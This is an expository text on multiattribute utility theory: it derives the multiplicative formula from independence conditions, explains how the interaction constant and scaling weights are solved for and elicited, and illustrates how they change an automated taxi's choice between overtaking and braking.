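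Keeney advised analysts to verify the assumptions with the decision-maker for each problem. He did so with the nurse who ordered blood in Cambridge before building her utility function. He also describes a study by Roche of how a small school district should divide its budget among four subjects. Roche first verified, for nine school officials and committee members, that each pair of attributes was preferentially independent of the others.

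Other specialists make a narrower claim than Jamson and colleagues. Bacchus and Grove consider judgements of utility independence "fairly natural and common". Ha and Haddawy (1999), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, agree that utility independence is common, but say that mutual utility independence often doesn't hold. They have the impression, which they don't support with a survey, that analysts tend to assume it anyway. For example, *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, a 2026 proposal for choosing doses in cancer trials, assumes that a drug's efficacy and toxicity are mutually utility independent.

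For vehicles, mutual independence is plausible for fuel, minor damage and short delays, but it fails in the example of the injured passenger. The choice between the scrape and the detour violates preferential independence, and the level crossing case violates utility independence. The trade-off between discomfort and delay also depends on injuries. A healthy passenger might accept hard braking and fast cornering to save three minutes, while a passenger with a suspected spinal injury would much rather lose the three minutes. The kind of injury matters too, because a passenger who is bleeding may want the fast ride. Gros and colleagues separated severe from minor harm in their Dutch survey, a distinction that may reflect the same kind of dependence.

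Someone may feel that a rough ride and a late arrival both matter much less after a death. Mutual utility independence can still hold if all the other attributes lose importance in the same proportion, because the person's order of preference over them stays the same. It fails if discomfort stops mattering altogether, because someone who preferred a smoother ride is then indifferent to it.

Assuming mutual independence probably does little harm in ordinary driving. If a manoeuvre has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, scoring delay wrongly by 0.1 in the outcomes with an injury changes the expected utility by only 0.0000001. But once an injured passenger is in the vehicle, the wrong utility curve for delay applies to every decision until they reach a hospital. No choice of weights can correct this, because under mutual independence the weights set one trade-off between delay and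 damage for all levels of injury. An owner who would scrape the car only to save a life has to accept a setting that misrepresents that preference, and a regulator who inspects the weights would see nothing wrong with them.

### What experiments have found

In 1976, von Winterfeldt tested the conditions directly in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*. His subjects considered even-chance gambles for bundles of petrol and minced beef. They adjusted a gamble or a bundle until they found it exactly as good as a standard. He then checked whether they remained indifferent in other contexts, as the conditions require.

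They violated all the conditions, but in two different ways. When they met a gamble or bundle that they had already matched to the standard, they tended to prefer it to the standard, whatever the context. Von Winterfeldt thought they might have matched the options badly or changed their minds afterwards. Since the bias didn't vary with context, it is weak evidence that preferences for petrol really depend on the amount of beef. But it does suggest that answers to indifference questions are unreliable, which is a problem for any method that depends on them.

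The evidence against additive independence was much stronger. Subjects tended to avoid gambles with extreme combinations, even when the alternative offered the same chance of each separate amount. For example, one gamble might give ten gallons of petrol and eight pounds of beef on heads and nothing on tails, while another gives the petrol on heads and the beef on tails. Someone with the preferences he found would choose the second gamble, to be sure of getting something. The effect didn't depend on how he worded the instructions or collected the answers, and he recommended testing for it before using an additive model.

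Health research also counts against additive independence, but sometimes in the opposite direction. According to *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, the empirical literature tends to reject adding the values of health and income, because extra wealth is worth more to people who are healthier and live longer. Such people would rather have health and money together than one without the other, unlike the subjects who preferred to be sure of either petrol or beef. A vehicle's attributes may well interact in both directions too, and mutual utility independence would then fail.

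The *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index* reports, for each of five urinary problems, how much worse life is with that problem at its worst level and the other four absent, on a scale from 0 for no problems to 1 for all five at their worst. If the harms were additive, the five numbers would sum to 1. They summed to 2.076 in one group of respondents and 3.158 in another, so each further problem makes less difference than the one before. The developers concluded that the multiplicative form was appropriate. The sums rule out adding the harms, but they don't show that the multiplicative form is right, because a more general function could produce the same sums.

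A better check is to compare the formula's results with scores that people give to whole outcomes. Researchers in Japan did this with a general health questionnaire in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*. For 53 common health states, they compared the multiplicative function's utilities with utilities they had measured directly by asking about lotteries. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.742, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.592 to 0.843. That is respectable for a short formula, but such a formula can still fail for particular people or combinations of harms, and for vehicles the rare and severe combinations matter most. An analyst could run the same check with driving outcomes, as long as the list included injuries together with delay, damage and discomfort.

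### What to do when a condition fails

The simplest remedy is often to redefine an attribute. Delay matters more to the bleeding passenger because it makes the injury worse. If the injury attribute measures the passenger's condition after treatment instead of at the scene, it already includes the medical harm from delay, and the delay attribute covers only the lost time. Delay and damage may then be independent of injuries. This takes few extra questions, but the software has to forecast how an injury will develop over the next twenty minutes, which a vehicle's sensors are poorly suited to support.

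The other remedies require more from the stakeholder. The table counts the judgements needed for injuries, delay and discomfort when each has five levels. A curve takes three judgements because the best and worst levels score 1 and 0 by convention. The counts exclude the questions that test the conditions.

| Method | What must still hold | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative function | Mutual utility independence | 12 |
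| Nest delay and discomfort | Utility independence within the pair, and between the pair and injuries | 13 |
| Multilinear function | Utility independence of each attribute on its own | 15 |
| Merge injuries and delay | Utility independence between the merged attribute and discomfort | 28 |
| Generalized additive model with two pairs | Additive independence of delay and discomfort at each fixed level of injury | 43 |
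| Score every outcome | Nothing | 123 |

*Merging* combines injuries and delay into one larger attribute, with each combination as a level. The stakeholder can then score "serious injury, ten minutes late" directly, which solves the problem at the level crossing. But this replaces two short curves with 25 combinations to score.

*Nesting* combines delay and discomfort into a trip-quality score, then combines that score with injuries. The two steps can have different interactions, so this method suits the stakeholder who prefers delay and discomfort to occur separately but delay and injury to occur together. It can't represent a spinal injury that changes the trade-off between delay and discomfort, because that trade-off must still be the same at every level of injury. For the whole vehicle tree, using one nest for each of the three groups raises the number of scaling constants only from eleven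 to fourteen.

A *multilinear function* multiplies the single-attribute scores in every possible combination and gives each combination its own constant, so some pairs of attributes can interact in one direction and others in the opposite direction. Yntema and Klem used this form for the Air Force pilots who judged the safety of landings, with three curves and eight constants for each pilot. Ha and Haddawy report that $n$ attributes need $2^n-1$ constants, which is 63 for six attributes and 2,047 for eleven, and that analysts usually give up on the form when there are more than three attributes. The multilinear form also wouldn't solve the problem at the level crossing, where delay by itself is not utility independent of the other attributes.

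Ha and Haddawy suggest leaving the constants unknown and asking the stakeholder to compare some whole outcomes. Each answer rules out some values of the constants, and the analyst can discard any option worse than another for all the remaining values. This works well for someone planning a holiday, who can pick from a short list of remaining options, but a vehicle needs a single action, so its designers would still have to specify how it chooses among them.

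A *generalized additive model* adds up scores for overlapping groups of attributes. For the injured passenger, it could be

$$u = f(\text{injuries},\text{delay}) + g(\text{injuries},\text{discomfort}),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are tables with 25 entries each. Both the value of a minute and the value of a smooth ride can now vary with the injury. The model is valid if the stakeholder is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same probabilities within each pair. Bacchus and Grove doubt that anyone could recognise this condition directly, and suggest working with simpler judgements, such as whether it matters that delay and discomfort coincide once the level of injury is fixed. The analyst can record the answers as a diagram, with a line between every two attributes whose coincidence matters. The largest groups in which every attribute has a line to every other are the groups that need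 tables. The software benefits too, because it only has to forecast the probabilities within each group. But this particular model can't express a dislike of long, rough rides. Adding a third table, for delay and discomfort, would raise the count from 43 to 59.

If only two attributes depend on each other, *Consistent Assessment Procedures Using Conditional Utility Functions* derives a condition that is weaker than utility independence but requires four curves instead of two. Keeney also suggests using different functions in different regions of the attribute space. A vehicle could have one function for outcomes with a serious injury and another for outcomes without one. That would roughly double the number of curves and constants, and the stakeholder would also have to make judgements that put the two functions on a common scale.

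When the conditions hold only roughly, Keeney thinks assuming them may still be a good approximation. Without that assumption, someone has to answer extra questions about their preferences. This is practical for a manufacturer or a regulator, who would answer them once for thousands of vehicles, but hardly for a passenger setting up a car before a trip. A regulator could fix the structure of the utility function and let passengers adjust a few constants within it. The regulator would then decide whether a minute matters more when someone is bleeding, and passengers who disagreed could not change that.

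## How independence leads to the multiplicative formula

If a stakeholder's preferences meet the independence conditions, an analyst can calculate utility with a formula that needs only one curve and one scaling constant for each attribute. The formula follows from the conditions in a few lines of algebra, which are easiest to understand with two attributes, such as delay and vehicle damage.

### Two attributes

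Let $x$ be the delay and $y$ the damage, and let $x^0$ and $y^0$ be their worst levels under consideration. Utility is 0 when both are at their worst and 1 when both are at their best.

With damage held at one level, $u$ becomes a curve over delay alone, which decision analysts call a *conditional utility function*. There is one such curve for each level of damage, and in general they could all have different shapes. But if delay is utility independent of damage, all of them rank lotteries over delay in the same order. Two utility functions that rank every lottery alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do. Each curve is therefore a shifted and stretched copy of the one at the worst level of damage:

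$$u(x,y)=f(y)+g(y)\,u(x,y^0),\qquad g(y)>0.$$

Here $f$ shifts the curve and $g$ stretches it. A negative $g$ would turn the curve upside down, so the stakeholder would prefer longer delays.

At the worst delay, $u(x^0,y^0)=0$, so $f(y)$ must equal $u(x^0,y)$. If damage is also utility independent of delay, the same argument works with the attributes swapped and a stretching factor $h(x)$. The two expressions describe the same utility, so

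$$u(x^0,y)+g(y)\,u(x,y^0)=u(x,y^0)+h(x)\,u(x^0,y),$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{g(y)-1}{u(x^0,y)}=\frac{h(x)-1}{u(x,y^0)}.$$

The left side depends only on damage and the right side only on delay. Changing the delay can't affect the left side, so both sides must equal a constant, $K$. This gives $g(y)=1+K\,u(x^0,y)$, and substituting it into the first expression gives

$$u(x,y)=u(x,y^0)+u(x^0,y)+K\,u(x,y^0)\,u(x^0,y).$$

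Keeney (1971) published this proof in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*. He started from a narrower condition, that a person's aversion to risk in one attribute doesn't depend on the level of the other, and then generalised it to utility independence.

The last step is to put both curves on a scale from 0 to 1. The scaling constant $k_1$ is the utility of an outcome with the best delay and the worst damage, so $u(x,y^0)=k_1u_1(x)$, and likewise $u(x^0,y)=k_2u_2(y)$. The formula becomes

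$$u=k_1u_1+k_2u_2+K\,k_1k_2\,u_1u_2.$$

The first two terms are a weighted sum, and the third makes the value of one attribute depend on the other. Multiplying by $K$ and adding 1 turns the right side into a product:

$$1+Ku=(1+Kk_1u_1)(1+Kk_2u_2).$$

This product is the reason for the name "multiplicative".

### More than two attributes

The proof also works when $y$ is a group of attributes. To add discomfort, the analyst can group it with damage, separate delay from the group, and then separate damage from discomfort. Mutual utility independence guarantees that each separation is valid.

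The same constant covers every pair of attributes. Suppose that separating delay from the rest gives the constant $K$, and separating damage from the rest gives $K'$. With discomfort held at its worst level, both results describe the same function of delay and damage. One has the interaction term $K\,k_1k_2u_1u_2$ and the other has $K'k_1k_2u_1u_2$, so $K$ and $K'$ must be equal. Because every pair shares this constant, the formula can't represent someone who would rather have injury and delay occur together but delay and discomfort occur separately.

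For $n$ attributes, the result is

$$1+Ku=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+Kk_iu_i).$$

With three attributes, multiplying out, subtracting 1 and dividing by $K$ gives

$$u=k_1u_1+k_2u_2+k_3u_3+K(k_1k_2u_1u_2+k_1k_3u_1u_3+k_2k_3u_2u_3)+K^2k_1k_2k_3u_1u_2u_3.$$

If $K=0$, only the first three terms remain, and the utility is a weighted sum. The additive formula is thus a special case of the multiplicative one.

The multilinear function contains the same products of scores, but each product has its own constant. Ha and Haddawy show that, under mutual utility independence, the constant for a product of $m$ scores is $K^{m-1}$ times the scaling constants of those $m$ attributes. The number of constants to assess therefore falls from $2^n-1$ to $n$, or from 2,047 to 11 for the vehicle tree. (The 2,047 constants must sum to 1, so a stakeholder would have to supply only 2,046.) With the multiplicative form, however,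 the stakeholder can't separately set how strongly each pair of attributes interacts.

The product form can also simplify the vehicle's forecasts. If the attributes vary independently, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, so the software can forecast each attribute separately even when $K$ isn't zero. Keeney derived this for two attributes. This simplification is of little use for crashes, though, because a collision tends to cause injury, damage and delay together.

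### Solving for the interaction constant

The stakeholder doesn't have to supply $K$. When every attribute is at its best level, all the scores and the total utility equal 1, so

$$1+K=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+Kk_i).$$

With two attributes, the solution is $K=(1-k_1-k_2)/(k_1k_2)$. With more, a computer can find it numerically. The equation always has $K=0$ as one solution, but that is the right one only if the scaling constants sum to 1. The sum determines the sign:

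- if the scaling constants sum to 1, then $K=0$ and the formula is additive;
- if they sum to more than 1, then $K$ lies between −1 and 0;
- if they sum to less than 1, then $K$ is above 0.

The rule follows from plotting both sides of the equation against $K$. The left side is a straight line with slope 1. The right side is a curve that bends upwards, and its slope at $K=0$ is the sum of the scaling constants. The two meet at $K=0$ and, because the curve bends upwards, can meet at most once more. If the sum is 1, the line only touches the curve at zero, so they don't meet again. If the sum is above 1, the curve is steeper than the line at zero, so it lies below the line just to the left of zero. At $K=-1$ the line has fallen to 0 while the curve is still positive, so they must cross between $-1$ and 0. If the sum is below 1, the curve lies below the line just to the right of zero and crosses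 it further on.

The interaction constant $K$ must be greater than −1 because each stretching factor $1+Kk_i$ must be positive, and so must their product, $1+K$. Without this restriction, an equation solver can return the wrong answer. For example, with three scaling constants of 0.2, the equation has two non-zero solutions, 2.81 and −17.8, and only the first is valid. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) cites Keeney and Raiffa for the result that there is at most one non-zero solution, but this is true only for values above −1.

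McManus and Ross (2004) give values of $K$ for two attributes with equal scaling constants in *"SSPARC Book" Material for Lecture 4*, a draft text for engineers who design space systems. The table also shows the total utility of two outcomes.

| Each scaling constant | $K$ | Utility: one attribute best, one worst | Utility: both scores at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.99 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | −0.82 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
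| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

In the top row, doing well on either attribute is almost enough. Economists call such attributes *substitutes*, because an improvement in one is worth less when the other is already good. In the bottom row, neither attribute is worth much without the other, so they are *complements*. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* proves that, for any number of attributes, all pairs are complements if $K$ is positive and substitutes if $K$ is negative. If a stakeholder thinks delay hardly matters once someone is hurt, she treats punctuality and freedom from injury as complements, so her $K$ is positive.

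The size of $K$ is harder to interpret than its sign. In the bottom row, $K$ is 80, but the number that multiplies $u_1u_2$ is only $80\times0.1\times0.1=0.8$. *An information theory for preferences* avoids the problem by writing the two-attribute formula with this number, which equals $1-k_1-k_2$ and always lies between −1 and 1. A regulator comparing two manufacturers' settings by $K$ alone could easily misjudge which one has the stronger interaction.

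The sign rule also reverses if the analyst measures harm instead of utility. The Incontinence Utility Index measured harm, and its scaling constants summed to more than 1, so the interaction constant on that scale is negative. Converting the same preferences to utilities, with 1 as the best outcome, turns a harm-scale interaction constant $K_h$ into $-K_h/(1+K_h)$, which is positive here. Two teams could therefore publish interaction constants with opposite signs for the same stakeholder.

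A value of $K$ close to −1 causes a more practical difficulty. McManus and Ross describe a design study in which $K$ was −0.998. One attribute had a scaling constant very close to 1, and every competitive design had the best score on it, so all their utilities fell between 0.99 and 0.99999. The ranking was still valid, but the utilities were hard to interpret and, in McManus and Ross's judgement, impossible to present. An automated vehicle could easily have the same problem. If the scaling constant for injuries is close to 1, nearly every outcome of an ordinary trip scores almost 1, and someone reading the vehicle's log would have to compare utilities to the fifth decimal place to see why it braked.

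### Two common misunderstandings

In a multiplicative utility function, a score of zero on one attribute does not generally make the total zero, though the name may lead people to assume it does. If it did, no score on the other attributes could make up for that zero. A stakeholder might even choose the formula for this reason, wrongly believing that it prevents any gain in time or comfort from making up for the worst level of injury.

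The formula doesn't work like that, because it multiplies the terms $1+Kk_iu_i$ and not the scores themselves. A score of zero makes its term equal to 1, which leaves the other terms unchanged. If attribute $i$ is at its worst level and all the others are at their best, the utility is

$$\frac{1-k_i}{1+Kk_i},$$

which is above zero whenever $k_i$ is below 1. With three scaling constants of 0.2, it is 0.51. A stakeholder who wants a veto needs a hard constraint.

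The total approaches a plain product of the scores only as all the scaling constants approach 0 and $K$ grows without bound. McManus and Ross are wrong that it is enough for some of the constants to approach 0. If $k_1$ approaches 0 while $k_2$ stays at 0.5, the two-attribute formula approaches $0.5u_2+0.5u_1u_2$, which is still positive when $u_1$ is zero. The plans that Ha and Haddawy compared, where a zero on either attribute made the total zero, belong to the limiting case in which the total is a plain product.

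Mutual utility independence leads to the multiplicative formula, and the additive formula, a weighted sum, also requires $K=0$. Another common mistake is to leave out this second condition. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013), a paper on search algorithms, recommends an additive function if all the attributes are mutually utility independent, and a multiplicative or multilinear one if they are not.

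The example of health and wealth from Bacchus and Grove refutes the additive claim. Dividing their utilities by 5, so that the best outcome scores 1, gives a scaling constant of 0.4 for health and 0.2 for wealth. The two attributes are mutually utility independent, but the constants sum to 0.6 and $K$ is 5. A weighted sum would assign 0.6 instead of 1 to a person with both health and wealth.

For vehicles, this mistake would leave out a preference that the stakeholder has. A programmer who starts from mutual utility independence and uses a weighted sum has assumed, without asking the stakeholder, that it makes no difference whether harms happen together. The standard test for additive independence would show whether it does, and because $K$ is the same for every pair of attributes, the analyst needs to test only one pair.

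Older papers can add to the confusion because the term has changed meaning. In *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, attributes are "mutually utility independent" if each one on its own is utility independent of the others. This is equivalent to the modern definition for two attributes, but for three or more it is weaker and leads only to the multilinear function.

### Which conditions are enough

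Keeney (1974) proved in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* that, for three or more attributes, the checks from the previous section are enough to establish that the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. These checks are that one attribute is utility independent of all the others and that each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. He thought it reasonable to expect decision-makers to judge whether these conditions hold, because each question involves either a trade-off between two attributes or a lottery over one. His example was a six-attribute problem about Mexico City's airport.

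Results in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) help explain why so few checks are enough. Suppose the attributes are delay, damage and discomfort, and the stakeholder has confirmed that delay is utility independent of the other two, that trade-offs between delay and damage don't depend on discomfort, and that trade-offs between delay and discomfort don't depend on damage.

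The first result extends judgements about sure outcomes to lotteries. If a pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, and one member of the pair is utility independent of everything else, then the pair is utility independent of the rest. So delay and damage together are utility independent of discomfort, and delay and discomfort together are utility independent of damage.

These two pairs overlap because both contain delay. Keeney's second result applies to two overlapping groups that are each utility independent of their complements. If the shared attributes are removed, what remains of each group is also utility independent of its complement, and so is the combination of the two remainders. Removing delay leaves damage in one pair and discomfort in the other, so damage, discomfort, and the two together are each utility independent of the rest. Every possible group now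 meets the condition. With more attributes, the same steps work on larger groups.

Keeney and others had reached related results before 1974. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (Keeney, 1971) introduced utility independence and showed that the additive function was a special case of more general ones. Keeney's 1975 survey credits Peter Fishburn, Richard Meyer and Robert Pollak with other sets of assumptions that lead to the same two formulas. William Gorman proved the theorem about overlapping groups for preferential independence in 1968. *Decomposition of utility functions on subsets of product sets* attributes the standard theorem to Pollak's 1967 paper and Keeney's 1974 paper.

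According to the same paper, the standard theorem covers only cases where every combination of attribute levels is possible. Otherwise, two additional conditions are needed, although the paper argues that many real problems satisfy them. Driving has impossible combinations, such as a car hitting a wall at high speed and coming away undamaged. An analyst could still ask a stakeholder to imagine such an outcome, but the answer may not mean much.

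The formula also depends on the range of levels that the analyst considered. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* shows that if utility has no upper or lower limit, either the additive formula holds or preferences over some attributes reverse. A vehicle's preferences could reverse in the same way if it met an outcome worse than any its designers planned for. Suppose injuries and delay each have a scaling constant of 0.3, so that $K$ is 4.4. The analyst sets the worst level at three injuries, and the score falls by one third with each injury. If the software extends that straight line, a crash with six injuries scores −1, and its term in the product is $1-4.4\times0.3$, or about −0.33. Because this stretching factor is negative, the vehicle would prefer longer delays among crashes with six injuries. Stopping the score at zero prevents this, but then the vehicle has no reason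 to prefer three injuries to six. Choosing a more severe worst level at the start is safer, though the analyst then has to reassess the curve and the constants.

### The link with exponential utility

An analyst can also arrive at the multiplicative formula from an ordinary weighted sum. Suppose a stakeholder ranks sure outcomes by $v=\sum w_iv_i$, where each $v_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and the coefficients $w_i$ sum to 1. To handle lotteries, the analyst bends this total into an exponential curve:

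$$u=\frac{1-e^{-rv}}{1-e^{-r}}.$$

The number $r$ measures *risk aversion*. If $r$ is positive, the stakeholder would rather have a value of $v$ for certain than a lottery with the same average, and if $r$ is negative, she prefers the lottery. As $r$ approaches 0, $u$ approaches $v$.

Setting $K=e^{-r}-1$ gives $1+Ku=e^{-rv}$. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

$$1+Ku=\prod_{i=1}^{n}e^{-rw_iv_i}.$$

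This is the multiplicative formula, with

$$k_i=\frac{1-e^{-rw_i}}{1-e^{-r}},\qquad u_i=\frac{1-e^{-rw_iv_i}}{1-e^{-rw_i}}.$$

When both coefficients of the weighted sum are 0.5 and $r=2$, both scaling constants are 0.73 and $K$ is −0.86. The coefficients and the scaling constants are different numbers, though people call both weights.

Taking logarithms also turns any multiplicative function with $K$ other than 0 back into a sum, with coefficients $w_i=\ln(1+Kk_i)/\ln(1+K)$. The equation for $K$ ensures that these sum to 1. So when the outcome of each action is certain, a weighted sum of suitably curved scores can produce any ranking that the multiplicative formula can. The interaction matters only under uncertainty, but a vehicle in traffic almost always faces some.

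This equivalence makes it harder to infer a moral view from the settings. A positive $K$ could come from someone who thinks lost time hardly matters once a person is hurt, or from someone who adds up the harms in a weighted sum and is willing to gamble on the total. Both would make the same choices and receive the same constants, so a regulator who inspected the vehicle couldn't tell which view its owner held.

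## Measuring the weights and what they change in a driving decision

The multiplicative formula needs a curve and a scaling constant for each attribute, and an analyst usually gets them by interviewing a stakeholder. Suppose the stakeholder is a transport official choosing settings for automated taxis in slow town traffic. She considers three attributes. Inside safety is the number of days a passenger is in pain from bruises, and outside safety is the same for a person outside the taxi. Both range from zero to seven days. Trip time ranges from arriving on time to arriving an hour late, which for many passengers means missing a train.

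### Drawing the curves

The analyst starts with trip time and asks the official to assume that nobody gets hurt. One route has a 50% chance of arriving 20 minutes late and a 50% chance of arriving an hour late. The other has a chance $p$ of arriving on time and is otherwise an hour late. The analyst varies $p$ until the official finds the two routes equally good. If this happens at $p = 0.4$, half the utility of being 20 minutes late equals 0.4, so being 20 minutes late scores 0.8. A few more questions like this give enough points to draw the curve, and the analyst draws the two safety curves the same way.

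McManus and Ross recommend this type of question and describe a real interview that used it. Kevin Ray of the US Air Force Research Laboratory was representing scientists who wanted a satellite to study the upper atmosphere. One attribute was the range of latitudes the data would cover, from 0 to 180 degrees. To score 30 degrees, the interview software asked Ray to choose between a satellite with a 50% chance of covering 30 degrees and a 50% chance of covering none, and an imaginary boat that would either cover all 180 degrees or never leave port because of a strike. Ray chose the boat when its chance of success was 25%, 30%, 35% or 45%, and the satellite when the boat's chance was 10% or 20%. The software took the midpoint between 20% and 25% and gave 30 degrees a score of 0.45. Ray's answers would fit any score from 0.40 to 0.50, and McManus and Ross don't claim greater accuracy than that.

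Both options in these questions are uncertain, unlike in the earlier cyclist example, where the stakeholder compared a certain injury with a lottery. McManus and Ross avoid certainties and very small or very large probabilities because people often misjudge them or have strong feelings about them.

Although the official could sketch the curve by hand more quickly, a vehicle should use the lottery curve, because its software will multiply the scores by probabilities. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, points out that not every number that expresses a preference can be used in this way. A sketch may show how much the official dislikes each delay without showing what risks she would take to avoid it. Timothy Spaulding compared the two methods in a study of a space-based radar, which McManus and Ross also describe. He interviewed the same person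 twice with lotteries and had him draw the curves twice. Neither method gave exactly the same curve both times, and the drawn curves were consistently gentler.

### Finding the scaling constants

To set the scaling constant for inside safety, the official considers an outcome in which the passenger is unhurt, someone outside is in pain for a week, and the taxi is an hour late. This outcome has the best level of inside safety and the worst levels of the other two attributes. She compares it with a lottery that gives the best level of all three attributes with probability $p$ and the worst level of all three otherwise. The scaling constant is the value of $p$ at which she is indifferent between the two. Suppose her answers are 0.5 for inside safety, 0.6 for outside safety and 0.2 for trip time. Their sum is 1.3, which is greater than 1, so the interaction constant $K$ must be negative, and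 solving the equation for it gives −0.62.

This comparison includes a guaranteed outcome, which McManus and Ross advise against. The analyst can instead offer a 50% chance of that outcome, with everything at its worst otherwise. The indifference probability is then half the scaling constant, so the official should answer 25% instead of 50%.

As Abbas explains, every expected utility has the same meaning as these answers. Any action, however many outcomes it has, is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and its expected utility is the probability of the best outcome in that lottery. For example, an action with an expected utility of 0.98 is as good as a 98% chance of the best outcome and a 2% chance of the worst.

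Ha and Haddawy describe another common method of assessing the ratios between pairs of scaling constants, in which the stakeholder ranks outcomes that differ only in those two attributes. These questions can be easier because they don't need probabilities. But constants of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 have the same ratios as constants of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.1, and $K$ is negative for the first set and positive for the second. At least one question therefore has to include a lottery to determine the size of the constants.

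Rescaling the constants to sum to 1, which is routine with a weighted sum, causes the same problem. It sets $K$ to zero and so discards whatever the official said about harms occurring together. The weights in Jamson and colleagues' example of a regulator sum to 1, so if they are scaling constants, the function in that example is additive.

### Checking the answers

The formula now predicts answers to questions that the analyst hasn't asked. For example, an outcome in which only the passenger is hurt and the taxi is on time should have a utility of 0.73. The analyst can test this by asking the official to compare that outcome with a lottery between the outcome that is best on every attribute and the one that is worst on every attribute. If she is indifferent when the probability of the best outcome is near 0.73, her answers are consistent. If she says 0.5, either one of her constants is wrong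 or the multiplicative formula doesn't fit her preferences.

Another check needs no probabilities. Suppose the curve for inside safety gives four days of pain a score of 0.4. Multiplying this by the constant for inside safety, 0.5, gives 0.2, the same as the constant for trip time. If the harm outside is the same, the official should therefore be indifferent between the taxi arriving on time with a passenger who will be in pain for seven days and arriving an hour late with one who will be in pain for four. She may well object when she sees this written out, and if she does, her constant for trip time is too high.

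Ha and Haddawy note that software can detect when a person's comparisons contradict each other, because no set of constants then fits them all. They consider it an open question how to identify which answer to discard. The analyst would probably show the official the conflict and let her decide.

Keeney also recommends varying the constants to see whether the best action changes, which is useful because people revise their answers. After reviewing his first interview, Ray raised the constant for the length of the satellite's mission from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowered the one for how quickly the data arrived from 0.15 to 0.1. He also changed a curve that had given two-year and four-year missions the same score. McManus and Ross report that $K$ rose from 0.07 to 0.28 as a result. But the two reported changes to the constants increase their sum by 0.15, which should have lowered $K$. Either Ray changed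 other constants as well, or one of the published figures is wrong.

### Biases that can change the sign of K

People tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to medium and large ones. Suppose an official's true constants are 0.45 for each kind of safety and 0.1 for trip time, so that her preferences are additive. If a 55% chance feels to her like 45%, she will answer 0.55 to both safety questions, and if a 5% chance feels like 10%, she will answer 0.05 for trip time. Her answers sum to 1.15, which makes $K$ about −0.43. The model would then imply that she prefers harms not to coincide, although she doesn't care whether they do. Making both options uncertain should reduce this error, since the distortion then affects both, but probably won't remove it.

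Von Winterfeldt's subjects had a different bias, tending to prefer an option they had already matched to a standard. McManus and Ross think errors from the lottery method are smaller than the ordinary noise in people's answers. That may be true for satellites, where designers mostly use the scores to rank designs. An automated vehicle would apply answers about probabilities between 20% and 70% to risks of one in a million. This is valid only if a one-in-a-million chance counts for exactly a millionth of a certainty, and nobody can check that by asking about probabilities between 20% and 70%.

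In McManus and Ross's experience, about half of potential subjects couldn't do the interview, either because they wouldn't accept the imaginary scenarios or because they were too close to some part of the problem. Their ideal subject knows what users need but has no personal stake in the result. In an interview about a taxi's ethics, that standard would exclude the injured cyclist, even though her stake is the reason for asking her.

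Keeney is more optimistic. He found that the interviews with the Cambridge nurse went very smoothly although she had no scientific training, and he suspected that willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education. The vehicle tree's eleven attributes aren't necessarily an obstacle either. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, assessed a utility function with ten attributes for members of a consulting firm, though they were considering their own company's policy. Each person has less to do in a survey like the one Gros and colleagues used.

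### Two actions with the same risks

The taxi is behind a cyclist on a wet street. Action A is to overtake across the centre line, with a 2% chance of hitting an oncoming motorcycle and hurting both the taxi's passenger and the rider. Action B is to brake and stay behind, with a 2% chance that a car hits the taxi from behind and hurts only the passenger, and another 2% chance that the taxi slides into the cyclist and hurts only her. These two accidents never happen together. Every injury causes seven days of pain, the worst level the official considered, and the taxi arrives on time in all cases. The probabilities are invented and far higher than in real traffic.

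The passenger and whoever is at risk outside each have a 2% chance of injury under either action, so an additive function gives A and B the same expected utility. The table compares the official's constants with those of a stakeholder whose utility function is additive and with a third set that sums to less than 1. Each set lists the constants for inside safety, outside safety and trip time, in that order.

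| | 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ | −0.62 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Utility if nobody is hurt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility if only the passenger is hurt | 0.725 | 0.600 | 0.454 |
| Utility if only someone outside is hurt | 0.638 | 0.600 | 0.454 |
| Utility if both are hurt | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Expected utility of A | 0.9840 | 0.9840 | 0.9820 |
| Expected utility of B | 0.9873 | 0.9840 | 0.9782 |

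For the official, action B has an expected utility of 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.725 + 0.02 × 0.638 = 0.9873 and action A has 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.9840, so the taxi brakes. With the third set of constants, it overtakes.

To avoid joint harm, the official would accept B even if each of its two risks rose from 2% to 2.5%, which would increase the expected number of injured people by about a quarter. The stakeholder with the third set would accept A until its risk rose from 2% to about 2.4%. These proportions stay the same if the probabilities are one in a million instead of one in fifty.

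If $q$ is the probability of each accident, the difference between the actions is

$$E[u(A)]-E[u(B)]=q\,K\,k_Ik_O\,(1+Kk_T),$$

where $k_I$, $k_O$ and $k_T$ are the constants for inside safety, outside safety and trip time. Everything on the right except $K$ is positive, so the sign of $K$ alone determines which action is better.

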